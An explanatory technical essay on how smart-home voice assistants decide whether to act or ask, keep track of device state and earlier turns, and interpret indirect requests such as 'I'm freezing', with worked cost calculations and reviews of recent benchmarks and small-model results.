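A system that isn't sure what a user means can compare the cost of guessing with the cost of asking. Let p be the probability that its best guess is right, C the cost of acting on a wrong guess, and Q the cost of a question. The system should ask if:

(1 − p) × C > Q

The left side is the probability of an error times the loss it would cause. The rule assumes that the user's answer resolves the ambiguity. Losses can be measured in any unit, such as seconds of the user's time, as long as both sides use the same one. More serious harm can be converted into the number of seconds someone would give up to avoid it. All the losses and probabilities below are invented.

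Suppose a user says "turn on the lamp" in a living room with two lamps, and the system is 80% sure which one the user means. A wrong guess takes the user about 10 seconds to correct, while a question takes 5. Guessing therefore loses 0.2 × 10 = 2 seconds on average, less than asking, so the system should turn on the lamp it thinks the user means. Asking would save time only if the guess were more than 50% likely to be wrong.

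Now suppose the house has electronic locks on its front and back doors, and the user says "unlock the door". The system assigns a 99% probability to the front door. If that guess is wrong, the front door may stay unlocked all night, so we count an error as a loss of 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours. The expected loss from guessing is 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 seconds. The system should ask, even though its guess is much more likely to be right than it was for the lamp. It should guess only if the chance of an error is below 5/10,000, or 1 in 2,000.

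If a user says "lock the door" and there are two doors, the system can lock both. This satisfies the user whichever door they meant, unless it locks out someone who is in the garden without a key. The system should look for an action like this before asking a question, though there won't always be one. For example, no single change to the target temperature will satisfy both readings of "turn the air conditioning down".

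For that command, suppose the system estimates a 60% chance that the user wants less cooling. If it acts on that guess and is wrong, the temperature moves the wrong way until someone notices, and the user loses perhaps 60 seconds. The expected loss is 0.4 × 60 = 24 seconds, so the system should ask. It should ask about the result, for example "Do you want it warmer or cooler?", because "Do you want me to turn it down?" would repeat the ambiguity.

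Alternatively, the system can act and announce what it has done: "Less cooling, now set to 25." A user who wanted the opposite can object at once, which might reduce the time lost to an error to 10 seconds. The expected loss is then 0.4 × 10 = 4 seconds, slightly less than the time a question takes. But the announcement has to be true. On the watches that McNeal describes, a spoken confirmation would have hidden the error.

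### Whether the probabilities are right

The rule depends on p, but a classifier's probabilities are often wrong. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 90% of the time when it gives a probability of 90%. Neural networks are often overconfident, especially about utterances unlike their training data.

The probabilities also cover only the intents on the system's list. In the earlier example with invented embeddings, "make it warmer" got over 99% for "raise temperature", but the only alternative was "play music". Changing the lamp colour wasn't on the list, so its probability was zero, however likely it was that the user meant the lamp.

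A system can also be calibrated on average but far too confident about one kind of command. Suppose it assigns a 95% probability to its interpretation of each of 1,000 commands, and 950 of those interpretations are right. Its confidence matches its accuracy overall, but it could have been right about only 30 of 60 versions of "turn the air conditioning down" and 920 of the other 940 commands. To find this, a developer has to check the ambiguous commands separately.

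A generative model may not give a probability for the whole call. One workaround is to run the same command ten times and count how often the calls agree. This detects uncertainty, but a model that has learned the wrong meaning of "down" may write the same wrong call all ten times.

Inaccurate probabilities matter much less for the lamp than for the lock. With the lamp, the system acts as long as its guess is more likely right than wrong, so it makes no difference whether a stated 80% is really 70%. With the lock, a developer would have to show that the error rate is below 1 in 2,000. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 6,000 unlocking commands even if the system makes no errors in the test, because the upper limit on the error rate is then roughly 3 divided by the number of commands. Few developers will have that many realistic examples. It is simpler to have the system ask before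 unlocking a door whenever the command could refer to more than one.

### What a question costs

Questions also become more disruptive as they add up. One question about a lamp is a minor interruption, but if a household gives 30 commands a day and the assistant asks a question after one in ten, it asks about 1,100 questions a year. Google seems to have noticed that its assistant asked too many questions in some cases and too few in others. In April it listed fewer unnecessary questions among its improvements, and in November it added the question for cases where several devices match. The two changes are compatible, since a question is only a nuisance when the answer is obvious or hardly matters.

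Suppose the first question of the day bothers the user as much as a 5-second delay, and each later question is like a delay 2 seconds longer than the one before, because the user is getting annoyed. The fourth question is then as bad as an 11-second delay. By that point the system should stop asking about the air conditioner and announce its guess, but it should still ask about the back door. Asking too often about lamps also makes questions about doors less useful, because people may get into the habit of saying "yes" without listening. "Front or back?" is therefore better than "Shall I unlock the back door?", since "yes" doesn't answer it.

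Asking is also less of a burden if the user can answer straight away. In April Google began rolling out a feature that keeps the microphone on for a few seconds after Gemini replies, so that the user doesn't have to say "Hey Google" again. This only helps if the system handles the next utterance properly, and Keverenge reports that in late November Google was still fixing bugs that affected follow-up commands. If an assistant asks "Front or back?" and then treats "front" as a new command, the user has to start again.

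The system can also mishear the user's answer. If it was 99% sure that the user meant the front door and then hears "back", either the user did mean the back door or the recogniser made a mistake. It can act on what it heard if the device is a lamp, but for a lock it should repeat the answer and wait for the user to confirm before opening anything.

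## Commands that depend on the state of the home or on earlier turns

An answer such as "front" makes no sense without the question before it. Many everyday commands also depend on something outside the words, even when the words are clear. The right response to "two degrees cooler" depends on the device state, meaning the devices' current settings. "Turn it off" depends on an earlier turn in the conversation, and "set the lights to my usual" depends on the user's habits.

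Some commands depend on habits that the user doesn't state. *AdaHome* (2026), an assistant that runs small models in the home, treats "I want to relax" as a request whose meaning varies with the user's preferences.

### One sentence, two homes

Suppose two people in different homes say "make it warmer". The first has a thermostat set to 20°C, so the system should raise the target to 21°C. The second has no heating that the system can control but has left a fan running, so the system should turn the fan off.

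A classifier that receives only the words of the command has to give the same output in both homes, so it can be right in at most one of them. More training data won't help, because the words are identical. The classifier could output a general label such as "warmer", but then other software would have to check the home's state to turn that label into a device call.

Newer systems, such as *SmartIntent* (2026), a design for building automation, therefore give the model the device state along with the request.

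A system that calculates a new setting from a recorded one gets the right result only if the record is up to date. Suppose the system has the thermostat recorded at 24°C, but someone has since turned it down to 20°C by hand. When the user says "two degrees cooler", the system subtracts 2 from 24 and sets the target to 22°C, which makes the room warmer. A message that contains only the change, like Amazon's AdjustTargetTemperature, avoids this error if the thermostat applies the change to its own current setting.

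### What earlier turns supply

| Utterance | What the system has to remember | Likely mistake without it |
|---|---|---|
| "Turn it off" | the device | turning off something else |
| "A bit more" | the device and the direction | reversing the last change |
| "No, the other one" | the device, the action and the previous setting | leaving the first change in place |

The command "a bit more" can easily lead a system to do the opposite of what the user wants. After "make it cooler", it means cooler still, but a system with no record of that earlier command might map "more" to a higher temperature setting and turn up the heat.

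If a system switches on the wrong lamp and the user says "No, the other one," it should switch that lamp off and the other one on. *SMH-Bench* (2026), a set of tests in simulated homes, includes corrections of this kind. In one, the system has changed the direction of a bedroom fan, and the user tells it to leave that room alone and turn on the fan in the boy's room. The system passes only if it also restores the first fan's original direction.

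If a user interrupts an assistant that is reading out a list and says "tell me more about this one", the system needs a record of which item it had reached aloud, not just which items it had planned to read. *PACE* (2026) tested 108 interruptions. A system that only cancelled its reply identified what the user meant in 25% of cases, while one that also tracked playback did so in 96%. For requests to elaborate, the score rose from 1 out of 36 to 34 out of 36. Both systems always responded, so a test that checked only for a response would have missed the difference.

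### Seven requests to three small models

In *TRAIL*, Masood, Vasisht and Gupta (2026) gave seven requests to three versions of the language model Qwen2.5, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The prompt described a home with a light and a thermostat in the living room, a light on the balcony and a lock on the front door. It also gave their current settings, including a target temperature of 21°C.

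When told to "make it a bit warmer", all three models raised the temperature. The two larger ones set it to 22°C, which the researchers counted as correct, and the smallest set it to 24°C. Another request was to set the living-room light to 40 and make the temperature 2 degrees cooler. All three models lowered the temperature, but only the largest set it to the correct 19°C. The other two set it to 20°C and 18°C, and none of the three set the brightness.

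Some of the other errors were more serious. When the user asked for the bedroom air conditioner, which this home doesn't have, the two smaller models set the living-room thermostat to 24 and 26, which would have warmed the living room when the user wanted to cool the bedroom. The largest model wrote a call to the nonexistent air conditioner, which would at least have had no effect.

Given the command "good night, secure the front door", the largest model wrote a call to unlock the door and then a call to lock it. The prompt printed in the paper lists the door as already locked, so the first call would have unlocked it. If the second call had failed, the door could have stayed unlocked all night. The smaller models wrote invalid calls, which would have left the door locked.

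All three models responded to "turn off the light" by turning off the living-room light. Masood and colleagues counted this as an error because the home has two lights and the user didn't say which one. But the prompt also lists the living-room light as already off and the balcony light as on. A person who knew this would probably have turned off the balcony light.

Seven requests are too few to estimate error rates, but they show that a model can interpret "warmer" correctly and still do the opposite of what the user wants on another command.

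### How Trail chooses an action

Trail, the system that Masood and colleagues built, doesn't write device calls word by word. It uses a decision model, which is a language model that scores a fixed list of options. This one, JevK5, is based on a model with 4 billion parameters and runs locally. For each request, it makes three choices:

1. It chooses a room from those in the home.
2. It chooses a device from those in that room.
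3. It chooses an operation from those the device supports.

The options come from the home's list of devices, so Trail can't choose an air conditioner that doesn't exist. This also limits the number of options in each choice. A home with 10 rooms, 5 devices per room and 4 operations per device has 200 possible operations, but Trail scores only 10 + 5 + 4 = 19 options.

Each list also has a "none" option. Trail follows the best real option at each step, even if "none" scores higher, and then multiplies the three probabilities:

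c = p(room) × p(device) × p(operation)

If c is below 0.27, Trail refuses the request. Here is how this could work for two requests in a home that has no fan (the probabilities are invented):

| Step | "Dim the living room light to 40%" | "Turn on the living room fan" |
|---|---|---|
| Room | living room, 0.95 | living room, 0.95 |
| Device | light, 0.90 | thermostat, 0.15 ("none" gets 0.80) |
| Operation | set brightness, 0.80 | set temperature, 0.60 |
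| Product c | 0.68 | 0.09 |
| Result | set brightness to 40 | refuse |

The threshold won't catch every ambiguous command. If two rooms each get 0.5 for "turn off the light" and the later choices are certain, c is 0.5 and Trail acts even though both rooms are equally likely. Trail did refuse this request in the seven-request test, probably because the decision model gave "none" much of the probability.

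Masood and colleagues chose the 0.27 threshold using a separate set of requests, and Trail applies it to every device. Trail can therefore act even when it estimates that the action is more likely wrong than right. This may suit a test that counts a wrong action and a needless refusal as one error each. By the act-or-ask rule, which also considers how serious a mistake would be, 0.27 is far too low for unlocking a door.

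Once Trail has chosen an operation, it works out the amount. For "2 degrees cooler", ordinary software subtracts 2 from the current setting. "A bit warmer" contains no number, so the decision model picks from a few values spread evenly across the thermostat's range, here 16 to 30°C, and then refines its choice. In the seven-request test, this raised the setting by 5 degrees to 26°C, a worse answer than any of the Qwen models gave. It was Trail's only error in the test, and a fixed default step would have avoided it.

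### How Trail did on larger tests

The larger tests build on HomeBench, a collection of commands for 100 simulated homes. Trek-Base has 14,166 requests, most of which GPT-5 reworded to sound more like everyday speech. Trek-Robust has about 2,000 requests in which the home, its description or the wording has changed. An answer counts as correct only if every call or refusal in it is exactly right.

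Trail's strongest competitor was Qwen3.5-4B, a model of the same size that the researchers had finetuned, or trained further, to write device calls. This finetuned generator did better on Trek-Base, with 89.7% to Trail's 86.2%. On Trek-Robust, Trail got 85.3% and the generator 69.8%. These are the scores for six of the nine categories in Trek-Robust:

| What the category tests | Trail | Finetuned generator | Best other system |
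|---|---|---|---|
| A change by a stated amount | 99.5% | 47.0% | 47.5% |
| The same words in two homes | 85.1% | 79.9% | 63.0% |
| Refusal when information is missing | 88.5% | 24.5% | 69.0% |
| Entirely new homes | 68.5% | 67.0% | 55.5% |
| The same home in another format | 85.5% | 91.0% | 86.0% |
| Homes with about 300 to 1,000 operations | 90.5% | 95.0% | 81.5% |

The first category is the most direct test of device state. Its commands request changes that are possible from one starting value but exceed the device's limits from another. "Two degrees cooler" is fine at 21°C, but if the thermostat is at 17°C and can't go below 16°C, the system should refuse. Trail scored almost 100% because ordinary software does the subtraction and checks the limits. That score is a good reason to leave arithmetic to software, but it doesn't show that Trail understands language better.

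In the second category, a system that doesn't use the description of the home can get at most one request in each pair right. The finetuned generator's 79.9% is well above that, so it clearly uses the description. Trail's lead here is only about five points.

When information is missing, the correct answer is always to refuse. The finetuned generator usually didn't, which is worrying if the missing information is whether a heater supports a particular command. A system that refused everything would get full marks in this category, but Trail also does well on requests that it should carry out. Low scores on Trek-Base need similar caution, because a system that always refused would score roughly 40%, the share of requests that are single commands the home can't carry out. Sasha, the assistant from King and colleagues, scored not much more than that in the researchers' reconstruction, at 46.3%.

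The finetuned generator beat Trail on every style of wording in Trek-Base:

| Wording | Trail | Finetuned generator |
|---|---|---|
| Original HomeBench command | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Everyday wording with all the details | 88.5% | 91.3% |
| Device not named | 81.7% | 86.5% |
| Only the goal | 70.3% | 77.1% |

An example of the last style is "It is too bright in the kitchen." VCU-LLM, which is built on a model with only 1 billion parameters, had the best score on these requests, 79.5%.

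GPT-5 wrote much of this wording to imitate how people talk. Its instructions were to keep every number and to join multiple requests with "Also", which real users do less reliably. GPT-5 also produced six of the nine categories in Trek-Robust, although an ordinary program produced the category with stated amounts. Trail and the finetuned generator were both trained on requests that GPT-5 had reworded in the same way, so they would probably do worse with real speech.

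Testing on familiar homes may also raise the scores. A version of Trail trained on 80 of the HomeBench homes did as well on the other 20 as a version trained on all 100. But both scored only about 69% on entirely new homes, which suggests that the HomeBench homes are quite similar to one another.

Trail is also fast enough for everyday use. Its median response time on Trek-Base was 0.17 seconds, compared with 0.53 for the finetuned generator.

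### Nicknames, corrections and "it"

Trail stores what it needs from earlier turns in a small database. If a user says "call the hallway light the front light", Trail saves the nickname. If the user later says "turn it off", the decision model selects which of the devices used in the last three turns "it" refers to, if any. Trail can also save a preferred value for a situation, such as 40% brightness for reading.

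To test this, Masood and colleagues built Trek-Memory, a set of 100 long conversations with 2,895 added turns that involve nicknames, preferences, corrections and the pronoun "it". Trail got 75.6% of these turns right, compared with 27.7% without its database. The finetuned generator got 42.5%, even with the whole conversation in its prompt. The generator did slightly better than Trail on the ordinary turns, at 89.8% to 87.0%.

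The test suits Trail because the added turns closely match the kinds of information its database stores. The corrections are also easier than those in *SMH-Bench*. In Trek-Memory, the user's first phrase doesn't match any device, so there should be nothing to undo. When a user corrects Trail, it repeats the command on the right device, but the paper describes no step that reverses the first action. If Trail turns on the wrong lamp and the user says "no, the other one", both lamps might end up on.

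Larger models are better at following commands that depend on earlier turns. In *SMH-Bench*, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed about 88% of these tasks. The smaller Qwen3.5-4B completed 48% when it had to answer at once from a full description of the home, and 65% when it could look up device settings as it went. With the full description, its success rate across all tasks was also lower in larger homes, falling from 55% in homes averaging five or six devices to 26% in one with 135.

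Training can make up for much of the difference in size. *HomeFlow* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B in simulated homes, where a program checked whether each action had produced the right settings. The model's score on tasks that depended on earlier turns rose from 65% to 93%, compared with 88% for GPT-5.5. On tasks that depended on a user's preferences, it rose from 54% to 77%, close to GPT-5.5's 79%. The test used the same simulator as the training, which probably helped the trained model.

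### Commands that grow shorter

People who often talk about the same thing use fewer and fewer words for it. Shan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PEC-Home*, simulated this with 1,780 dialogues between users and a home assistant. Each contains four commands that ask for the same thing in progressively less detail:

- Level 1 gives everything, such as the bedroom air conditioner at 26 degrees at 10 p.m.
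- Level 2 leaves out the room.
- Level 3 also leaves out the operation and the values, as in "Can you do something with the air conditioner before I sleep?"
- Level 4 gives only the device and asks the assistant to take care of it.

In one part of the test, three people with different preferences share a home. In the other, one person's preferences change with conditions in the home. For some trials, a program stored earlier commands and the resulting device calls, then added the three closest matches to the model's prompt. These are the results for GPT-4o, a model from 2024:

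| Test | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared home, no history | 56.0% | 5.1% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| Shared home, with history | 93.1% | 92.7% | 76.1% | 55.7% |
| Changing preferences, with history | 91.6% | 88.3% | 61.2% | 50.7% |

Nobody could guess the right room and temperature from "take care of the air conditioner" alone, so the low scores without history are weak evidence of the model's ability. The researchers also finetuned a model with 7 billion parameters, which improved on detailed commands but did very badly on vague ones. Its prompt contained no history either, so its low scores on vague commands are also weak evidence of its ability.

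The drop from 93.1% to 55.7% with history is more informative. Shan and colleagues examined 100 errors by Qwen2.5-7B, another model with access to history. In 38 of them, the model did not use the history. In 39, it left out the room or gave the wrong one, and in the other 23, a value such as the time was wrong or missing.

The search for earlier commands may be part of the problem. "Take care of the air conditioner" resembles almost any past command about that device, including one to turn it off. Opposite commands tend to have similar embeddings, so the search could easily return the wrong one.

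GPT-4o wrote the commands because privacy rules prevented the researchers from collecting real ones at scale. The commands become vaguer but not much shorter, falling from about 42 tokens (words or pieces of words) at level 1 to 28 at level 4. A real user might just say "aircon, please". The scoring is also strict. In one example, the model failed for turning on the air conditioner at 7:00 because the user had previously asked for 7:13. A sensible assistant might respond to such a vague command by asking what time the user wants.

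*Trust Your Memory* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used anonymised records from real users of a smart-home assistant. On 389 test cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 79% right, GPT-5 got 73%, and an 8-billion-parameter model that the team had trained for the task got 74%. In a month-long live test, the team's method raised the assistant's task completion rate by 1.34%. The gain was small, but most commands probably don't depend on stored habits.

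In 53 of the test cases, the right response was to ignore the user's stored habits and not save anything new. Gemini and GPT-5 each got about a quarter of these wrong. Using a habit at the wrong moment can reverse a command. Suppose a user usually sets the bedroom to 24°C, the thermostat is now at 22°C, and the user says "make it cooler". A system that applies the usual setting will make the room warmer. Under Trail's rules, a value or direction in the command always overrides a saved preference.

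## Indirect requests and what small models do not know

A stored habit can fill in a detail that a command leaves out, but "I'm freezing" is an indirect request that mentions no device, setting or action. Most people who heard it would turn on the heating. A language model small enough to run on a home device may not make that connection, either because it never learned the relevant fact or because it learned the fact and didn't use it.

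### From "I'm freezing" to the thermostat

Written out in full, the reasoning takes more steps than people notice:

1. The speaker is uncomfortably cold, though not literally freezing.
2. People who are uncomfortably cold usually want to be warmer.
3. The speaker is telling the assistant because it can do something about this.
4. People feel warmer in a warmer room.
5. Heating warms a room, and raising the thermostat's target makes the heating run.
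6. The room has a heater that the assistant can control.
7. The assistant should therefore raise the target temperature.

Any of these premises can be false. If someone has left the air conditioner running at 17°C, the best response is to turn it off. If the speaker is on the phone describing a ski trip, the system should do nothing.

A keyword matcher skips the reasoning altogether. A developer writing a rule for "lower temperature" will list "cool" and "cold", and may well add "chilly" and "freezing", since the words belong together. The rule then turns the heating down. In a command, the temperature word usually describes what the user wants, but in a complaint it describes what the user wants to get rid of. These examples come from the test set for *AdaHome*, the home assistant that runs small models locally:

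| Utterance | What the keyword suggests | What the speaker wants |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm freezing in the bedroom" | cooling | heating |
| "my feet are cold in the living room" | cooling | heating |
| "make it less chilly in here" | cooling | heating |
| "it's getting a bit warm in the living room" | heating | cooling |

Reversing the direction for every complaint would fix these four examples, but the program would first have to recognise a complaint. "It's lovely and warm in here" contains the same keyword as the last example, but the speaker wants no change. Embeddings don't solve the problem either. In the Intent Semantics Toolkit's tests, encoders nearly always placed a request closer to its own negation than to an indirect request for the same thing.

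### What speakers imply

The philosopher Paul Grice explained in lectures in 1967 how listeners work out what a speaker means from what they say. He called the implied part an implicature. He assumed that people in a conversation normally cooperate by giving enough information but not too much, saying what they believe, staying relevant and trying to be clear. If a remark taken literally would break one of these rules, the listener looks for a meaning that follows the rule.

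In one of Grice's examples, a motorist has run out of petrol and a passer-by mentions that there is a garage round the corner. The remark would be irrelevant unless the passer-by thought the garage was open and had petrol to sell, so the motorist infers both. "I'm freezing" works in much the same way when said to an assistant that controls a thermostat. It would be irrelevant if it only described how the speaker feels, but it is relevant if the speaker wants heat.

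A speaker can cancel an implicature without contradiction, as in "I'm freezing, but leave the heating alone, I'm going out". But "turn up the heating, but leave the heating alone" contradicts itself. An indirect request is therefore weaker evidence of what the user wants than a direct command, and any explicit instruction should override it.

The implied request also usually stays the same when the wording changes. "I'm shivering", "I can't feel my toes" and "it's like the Arctic in here" all hint that the speaker wants the room warmer, so a developer can never list every keyword.

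Grice was describing talk between people. His assumption of relevance is fairly safe for an assistant after a wake word, because someone who says "Hey Google, I'm freezing" almost certainly wants something done. It is less safe when the microphone stays on after a reply, since the speaker may be talking to someone else in the room.

### How much a small model can store

A small model might lack some of the premises because it has fewer parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model learns. Its training data may also be narrow. Data made up mostly of device commands will contain "turn on the heater" many times, but perhaps never "my feet are cold". Developers also often make a small model by compressing a larger one, which can lose some of the larger model's knowledge. They may store each parameter less precisely, or train a small model to imitate the larger one's answers, which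 passes on only the knowledge those answers use.

Allen-Zhu (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured capacity with controlled sets of facts, such as which city is the capital of the USA. The models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, even when each parameter was rounded to 8 bits. Moderate rounding therefore doesn't seem to erase facts, though coarser rounding may. By this estimate, a 7-billion-parameter model could store more knowledge than the English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

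A model with 3 billion parameters would have room for about 6 billion bits. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, estimates that the year an institution was founded takes about 9 bits, because there are roughly 500 plausible years. At that rate, the model could hold about 670 million founding years. The real number would be much lower, because the model also has to store grammar, skills and the names of the institutions. Even so, a shortage of space is very unlikely to explain why a model of this size would lack the fact that heaters warm rooms.

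The facts that small models lack are mostly rarer ones. Li compared 93 models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on questions at seven levels of obscurity. A tenfold increase in size raised the overall score by about 16 percentage points, with gains of 7 points at the easiest level and 30 at the fourth. Part of this difference between levels comes from the study's design, because Li used a model with half a billion parameters to decide which questions counted as easiest. The pattern still fits the idea that models first learn the facts repeated most often, and people frequently write about heaters and cold rooms.

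Li also found no measurable increase in the number of facts stored by newer models compared with older ones of the same size, even though small models have become much better at reasoning. Next year's 3-billion-parameter model will therefore probably contain no more information than this year's about how a particular brand's "eco" mode works, though it may be better at using the information it has.

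### Common sense in small models

Li's questions are about things like dates and researchers. Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *General Decision Models*, provide evidence closer to the problem of the cold speaker. They tested Kev, a family of decision models like the one in Trail. These are the scores on 200 questions from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge on which guessing would get 20%:

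| Parameters | Correct |
|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 56.5% |
| 4 billion | 83.5% |
| 9 billion | 80.5% |
| 27 billion | 88.5% |

The smallest model is clearly worse. Above 4 billion parameters, size makes little difference, and with only 200 questions the dip at 9 billion could easily be chance. Poor common sense is a much bigger concern in a model with under a billion parameters than in one with 4 billion. But the questions list the possible answers, which makes them easier than working out what to do when a user says "I'm freezing".

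A model's number of parameters is a poor guide to how well it handles explicit home commands. Hewitt (2026), in *Speaking to the Edge*, tested 14 models on 390 such commands in three simulated homes. Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters averaged 81%, ahead of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion (75%) and Yi with 9 billion (68%). Much of this lead came from a home that had only lights, where the right response to most commands was to do nothing. In the home with the most devices, Qwen scored 69%, about the same as Llama.

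The small model's most common error in that home was choosing no device when a suitable one was available. It did this with 24% of the commands, though this error at least does not reverse the requested action.

### Missing facts and unused facts

A wrong answer doesn't show whether a fact is missing from a model or stored but unused. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) separated the two using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original text leading up to the fact and asked it either to continue the text or to answer a question placed at the end. To check whether the model could use the fact, they asked about it without the surrounding text, in different wordings and from both directions. For example, they might ask where the band Oasis played its first gig, or which band played its first gig at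 that club.

Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters had not stored 85% of the facts. At 27 billion parameters, that figure fell to 23%, but the larger model couldn't recall many of the facts it had stored. The strongest models in the study had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, yet failed to recall about a quarter to a third of all the facts when they had to answer immediately. Letting models reason first recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that they couldn't recall directly, but far fewer of the facts they hadn't stored.

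Most of these facts are much more obscure than the ones needed to understand "I'm freezing", so the 85% doesn't mean that a small model lacks most common sense. The developer of a home assistant could still use the method to ask the model what a heater does to a cold room and what people who feel cold usually want. If the model answers both questions correctly but turns on the air conditioner when someone says "I'm freezing", more facts won't help. It needs practice in using the facts it already has, or a chance to reason before it acts.

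Large models also fail to use everyday facts. In *BrainBench*, Tang (2026) asked eight Claude and GPT models 100 questions that most people would find easy, such as whether to walk or drive to the rental lot to return a car. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning, got 80%, and GPT-4o, an older model, got 40%. Stronger models have come out since. Even the better models tested sometimes answered a question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on another. A model that sometimes gets the car question right probably has the facts it needs.

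### AdaHome's three kinds of command

AdaHome is designed to reason only when a command requires it. It uses Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, which first sorts each command into one of three types:

| Type | Example | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | "Turn on bedroom light" | the model writes the action at once |
| Indirect | "The room is too hot" | the model writes a very short note, then the action |
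| Ambiguous | "I want to relax" | the same, but the user must confirm the action |

The note can have at most eight words. For "guests are arriving", the note is "Guests arriving requires lighting and heating adjustments", and the action turns on the living-room light and heater. For "I'm freezing in the bedroom", a note such as "speaker is cold, needs bedroom heater" would connect the complaint to the heater before the model chose a device. Ordinary software then checks that the devices and settings exist, and prompts the model again if they don't.

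The researchers compared AdaHome with three other designs, which they rebuilt around the same small model. Sasha checks whether a request is feasible, filters the devices and then plans. SAGE calls a series of software tools until it is ready to act. Harmony reasons at length about every command and then applies rules to check the result. The test had 30 commands of each type, in a simulated home with 12 devices:

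| System | Direct | Indirect | Ambiguous | Time for a direct command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaHome | 86.7% | 86.7% | 88.9% | 10.5 seconds |
| SAGE | 63.3% | 67.8% | 84.4% | 18.0 seconds |
| Sasha | 56.7% | 63.3% | 30.0% | 15.1 seconds |
| Harmony | 41.1% | 65.6% | 92.2% | 28.8 seconds |

The times are for a cheap computer costing about £200 to £300. All of them are slow for turning on a light.

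With 30 commands per type, each command changes the score by more than 3 percentage points. AdaHome's 86.7% on indirect commands is consistent with a true success rate of about 70% to 95%, and its score on ambiguous commands differs from Harmony's by a single command. The researchers ran everything three times, but with settings that keep randomness low, so the repeats add little information.

The columns also use different standards. A direct command counted as a success only if every device ended in exactly the right state. For the other two types, a larger language model, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters, judged whether the actions were appropriate. This probably helps explain why Harmony did so badly on commands like "turn on the bedroom light" and so well on "make it cozy in here". Switching on an extra lamp is an error in the first case but may be appropriate in the second.

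The judge agreed well with human raters on a sample of 48 results, with a kappa of 0.83 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). But the raters were members of the research team and used the same criteria as the judge. The judge also gave only a pass or a fail, so the scores don't show how many of the failures were reversed actions.

### Whether extra reasoning harms plain commands

The heavier designs failed on direct commands in different ways. In 38% of cases, Harmony activated something the user hadn't asked for. Sasha never did this, but in 43% of cases it left out a required device, often because an early filtering step had removed it. SAGE sometimes kept calling tools without ever acting. The researchers conclude that when a command is clear, more reasoning gives a small model more chances to make a mistake.

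This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, since the four systems also differ in their prompts, their checks and the number of steps. AdaHome provides some evidence that brief reasoning does little harm. Its first step sorted only 76% of the commands correctly and sent some direct ones to the part that writes a note, but the system still generally carried these out correctly.

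Hewitt ran a cleaner comparison with larger models, using the same commands and changing only the prompt. Adding instructions to think step by step had mixed effects on the average score:

| Model | Short prompt | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 87.7% | 89.7% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 87.5% | 83.5% |
| Cogito, 14 billion | 85.2% | 83.4% |

Most of Gemma's loss came from the home that had only lights, where its score fell from 98% to 87%. The longer prompt probably led it to act when it should have done nothing, much as Harmony did. A 3-billion-parameter model might react differently, but a developer should at least retest plain commands after adding reasoning for indirect ones.

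### Supplying the missing premises

A model doesn't have to store every premise itself. King, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Thoughtful Things*, combined a small model with a formal description of a single device, either a lamp or a thermostat. The small models were Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, and Gemma, with 2 billion. The training works backwards from the device:

1. A developer lists the device's states and the settings and sensor readings that are possible in each. For a thermostat that is heating, these might be a target from 10 to 30°C and the current room temperature.
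2. A program generates many random but valid states.
3. A large language model writes a command that would lead to each state. For a thermostat heating to 24°C, it might write "I'm freezing". It also writes questions about the state and answers to them.
4. The small model trains on these examples.
5. A larger model then helps to refine the small one through repeated feedback.

Nobody has to label data by hand, and the model runs on a Raspberry Pi 5. The training covers commands at three levels of detail, such as "set to 50% brightness", "make it dimmer" and "it's too bright". The last is an indirect request, which a training set of plain commands would not include.

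The device description can supply only some of the premises, such as the presence of a heater and its maximum target temperature. King and colleagues point out that such descriptions tend to lack information about moods and human situations, which the language models have to provide. If the large model wrongly paired "I'm freezing" with a cooling state, the small one could learn the mistake. A thermostat trained this way also has no information about other devices, so it might turn up the heating when the air conditioner is causing the cold.

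Another way to supply knowledge is retrieval, in which the system searches a collection of documents for relevant text and adds it to the prompt. This suits rare facts, such as how a certain "eco" mode works, but it can fail on indirect requests because the search may return the wrong text. The passage closest to "I'm freezing" in a heating manual could well be about frost protection, a mode that keeps an empty house just warm enough to stop the pipes from freezing. If the system turned that mode on, the speaker would get much colder.

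The model must also be able to use the text. In a test of finding the right passage in a long English text, Duan and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter Kev scored 99%, while the 0.8-billion-parameter version scored 28.5%. Adding pages of background could therefore make little difference for a very small model.

AdaHome stores knowledge about the user outside the model, as a record of actions the user has confirmed or corrected. When a new request resembles earlier ones, each earlier case gets a weight:

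weight = similarity³ × e^(−0.1 × age in days)

The estimated probability that the user wants a device on is the total weight of the cases in which it was on, divided by the total weight of all cases. Suppose "make it cozy" matches two earlier requests with a similarity of 0.9 each, one from yesterday with the heater on and one from two weeks ago with it off. Their weights are about 0.66 and 0.18, so the estimated probability that the user wants the heater on is 0.66/0.84, or 79%.

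In simulated conversations where the user's preference stayed the same, this method reproduced it 87.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for putting similar past interactions into the prompt. But the formula doesn't include the weather, so after a winter of cozy evenings with the heater on, it would favour the heater on the first hot evening of the year, and the user would have to catch the mistake at the confirmation step.

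### How much size explains

A small model can improve considerably without being made larger, which suggests that size is not the main cause of these errors. Duan and colleagues gave their whole set of decision questions to Qwen3.5, a 4-billion-parameter model. It got 61% right when it answered at once and 71% when it had time to reason. They then trained it to give immediately the answers it would have reached by reasoning, without using a larger model or any correct answers. After training, it scored 72% without reasoning first. Part of the gain may come from the answer format, since the trained model can choose only valid options. But the training added no outside facts, so the model must already have had much of what it needed.

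VCU-LLM's finetuned 1-billion-parameter model did best on requests that state only a goal, and it beat systems built on models four times as large. This is further evidence that training can make up for a model's small size.

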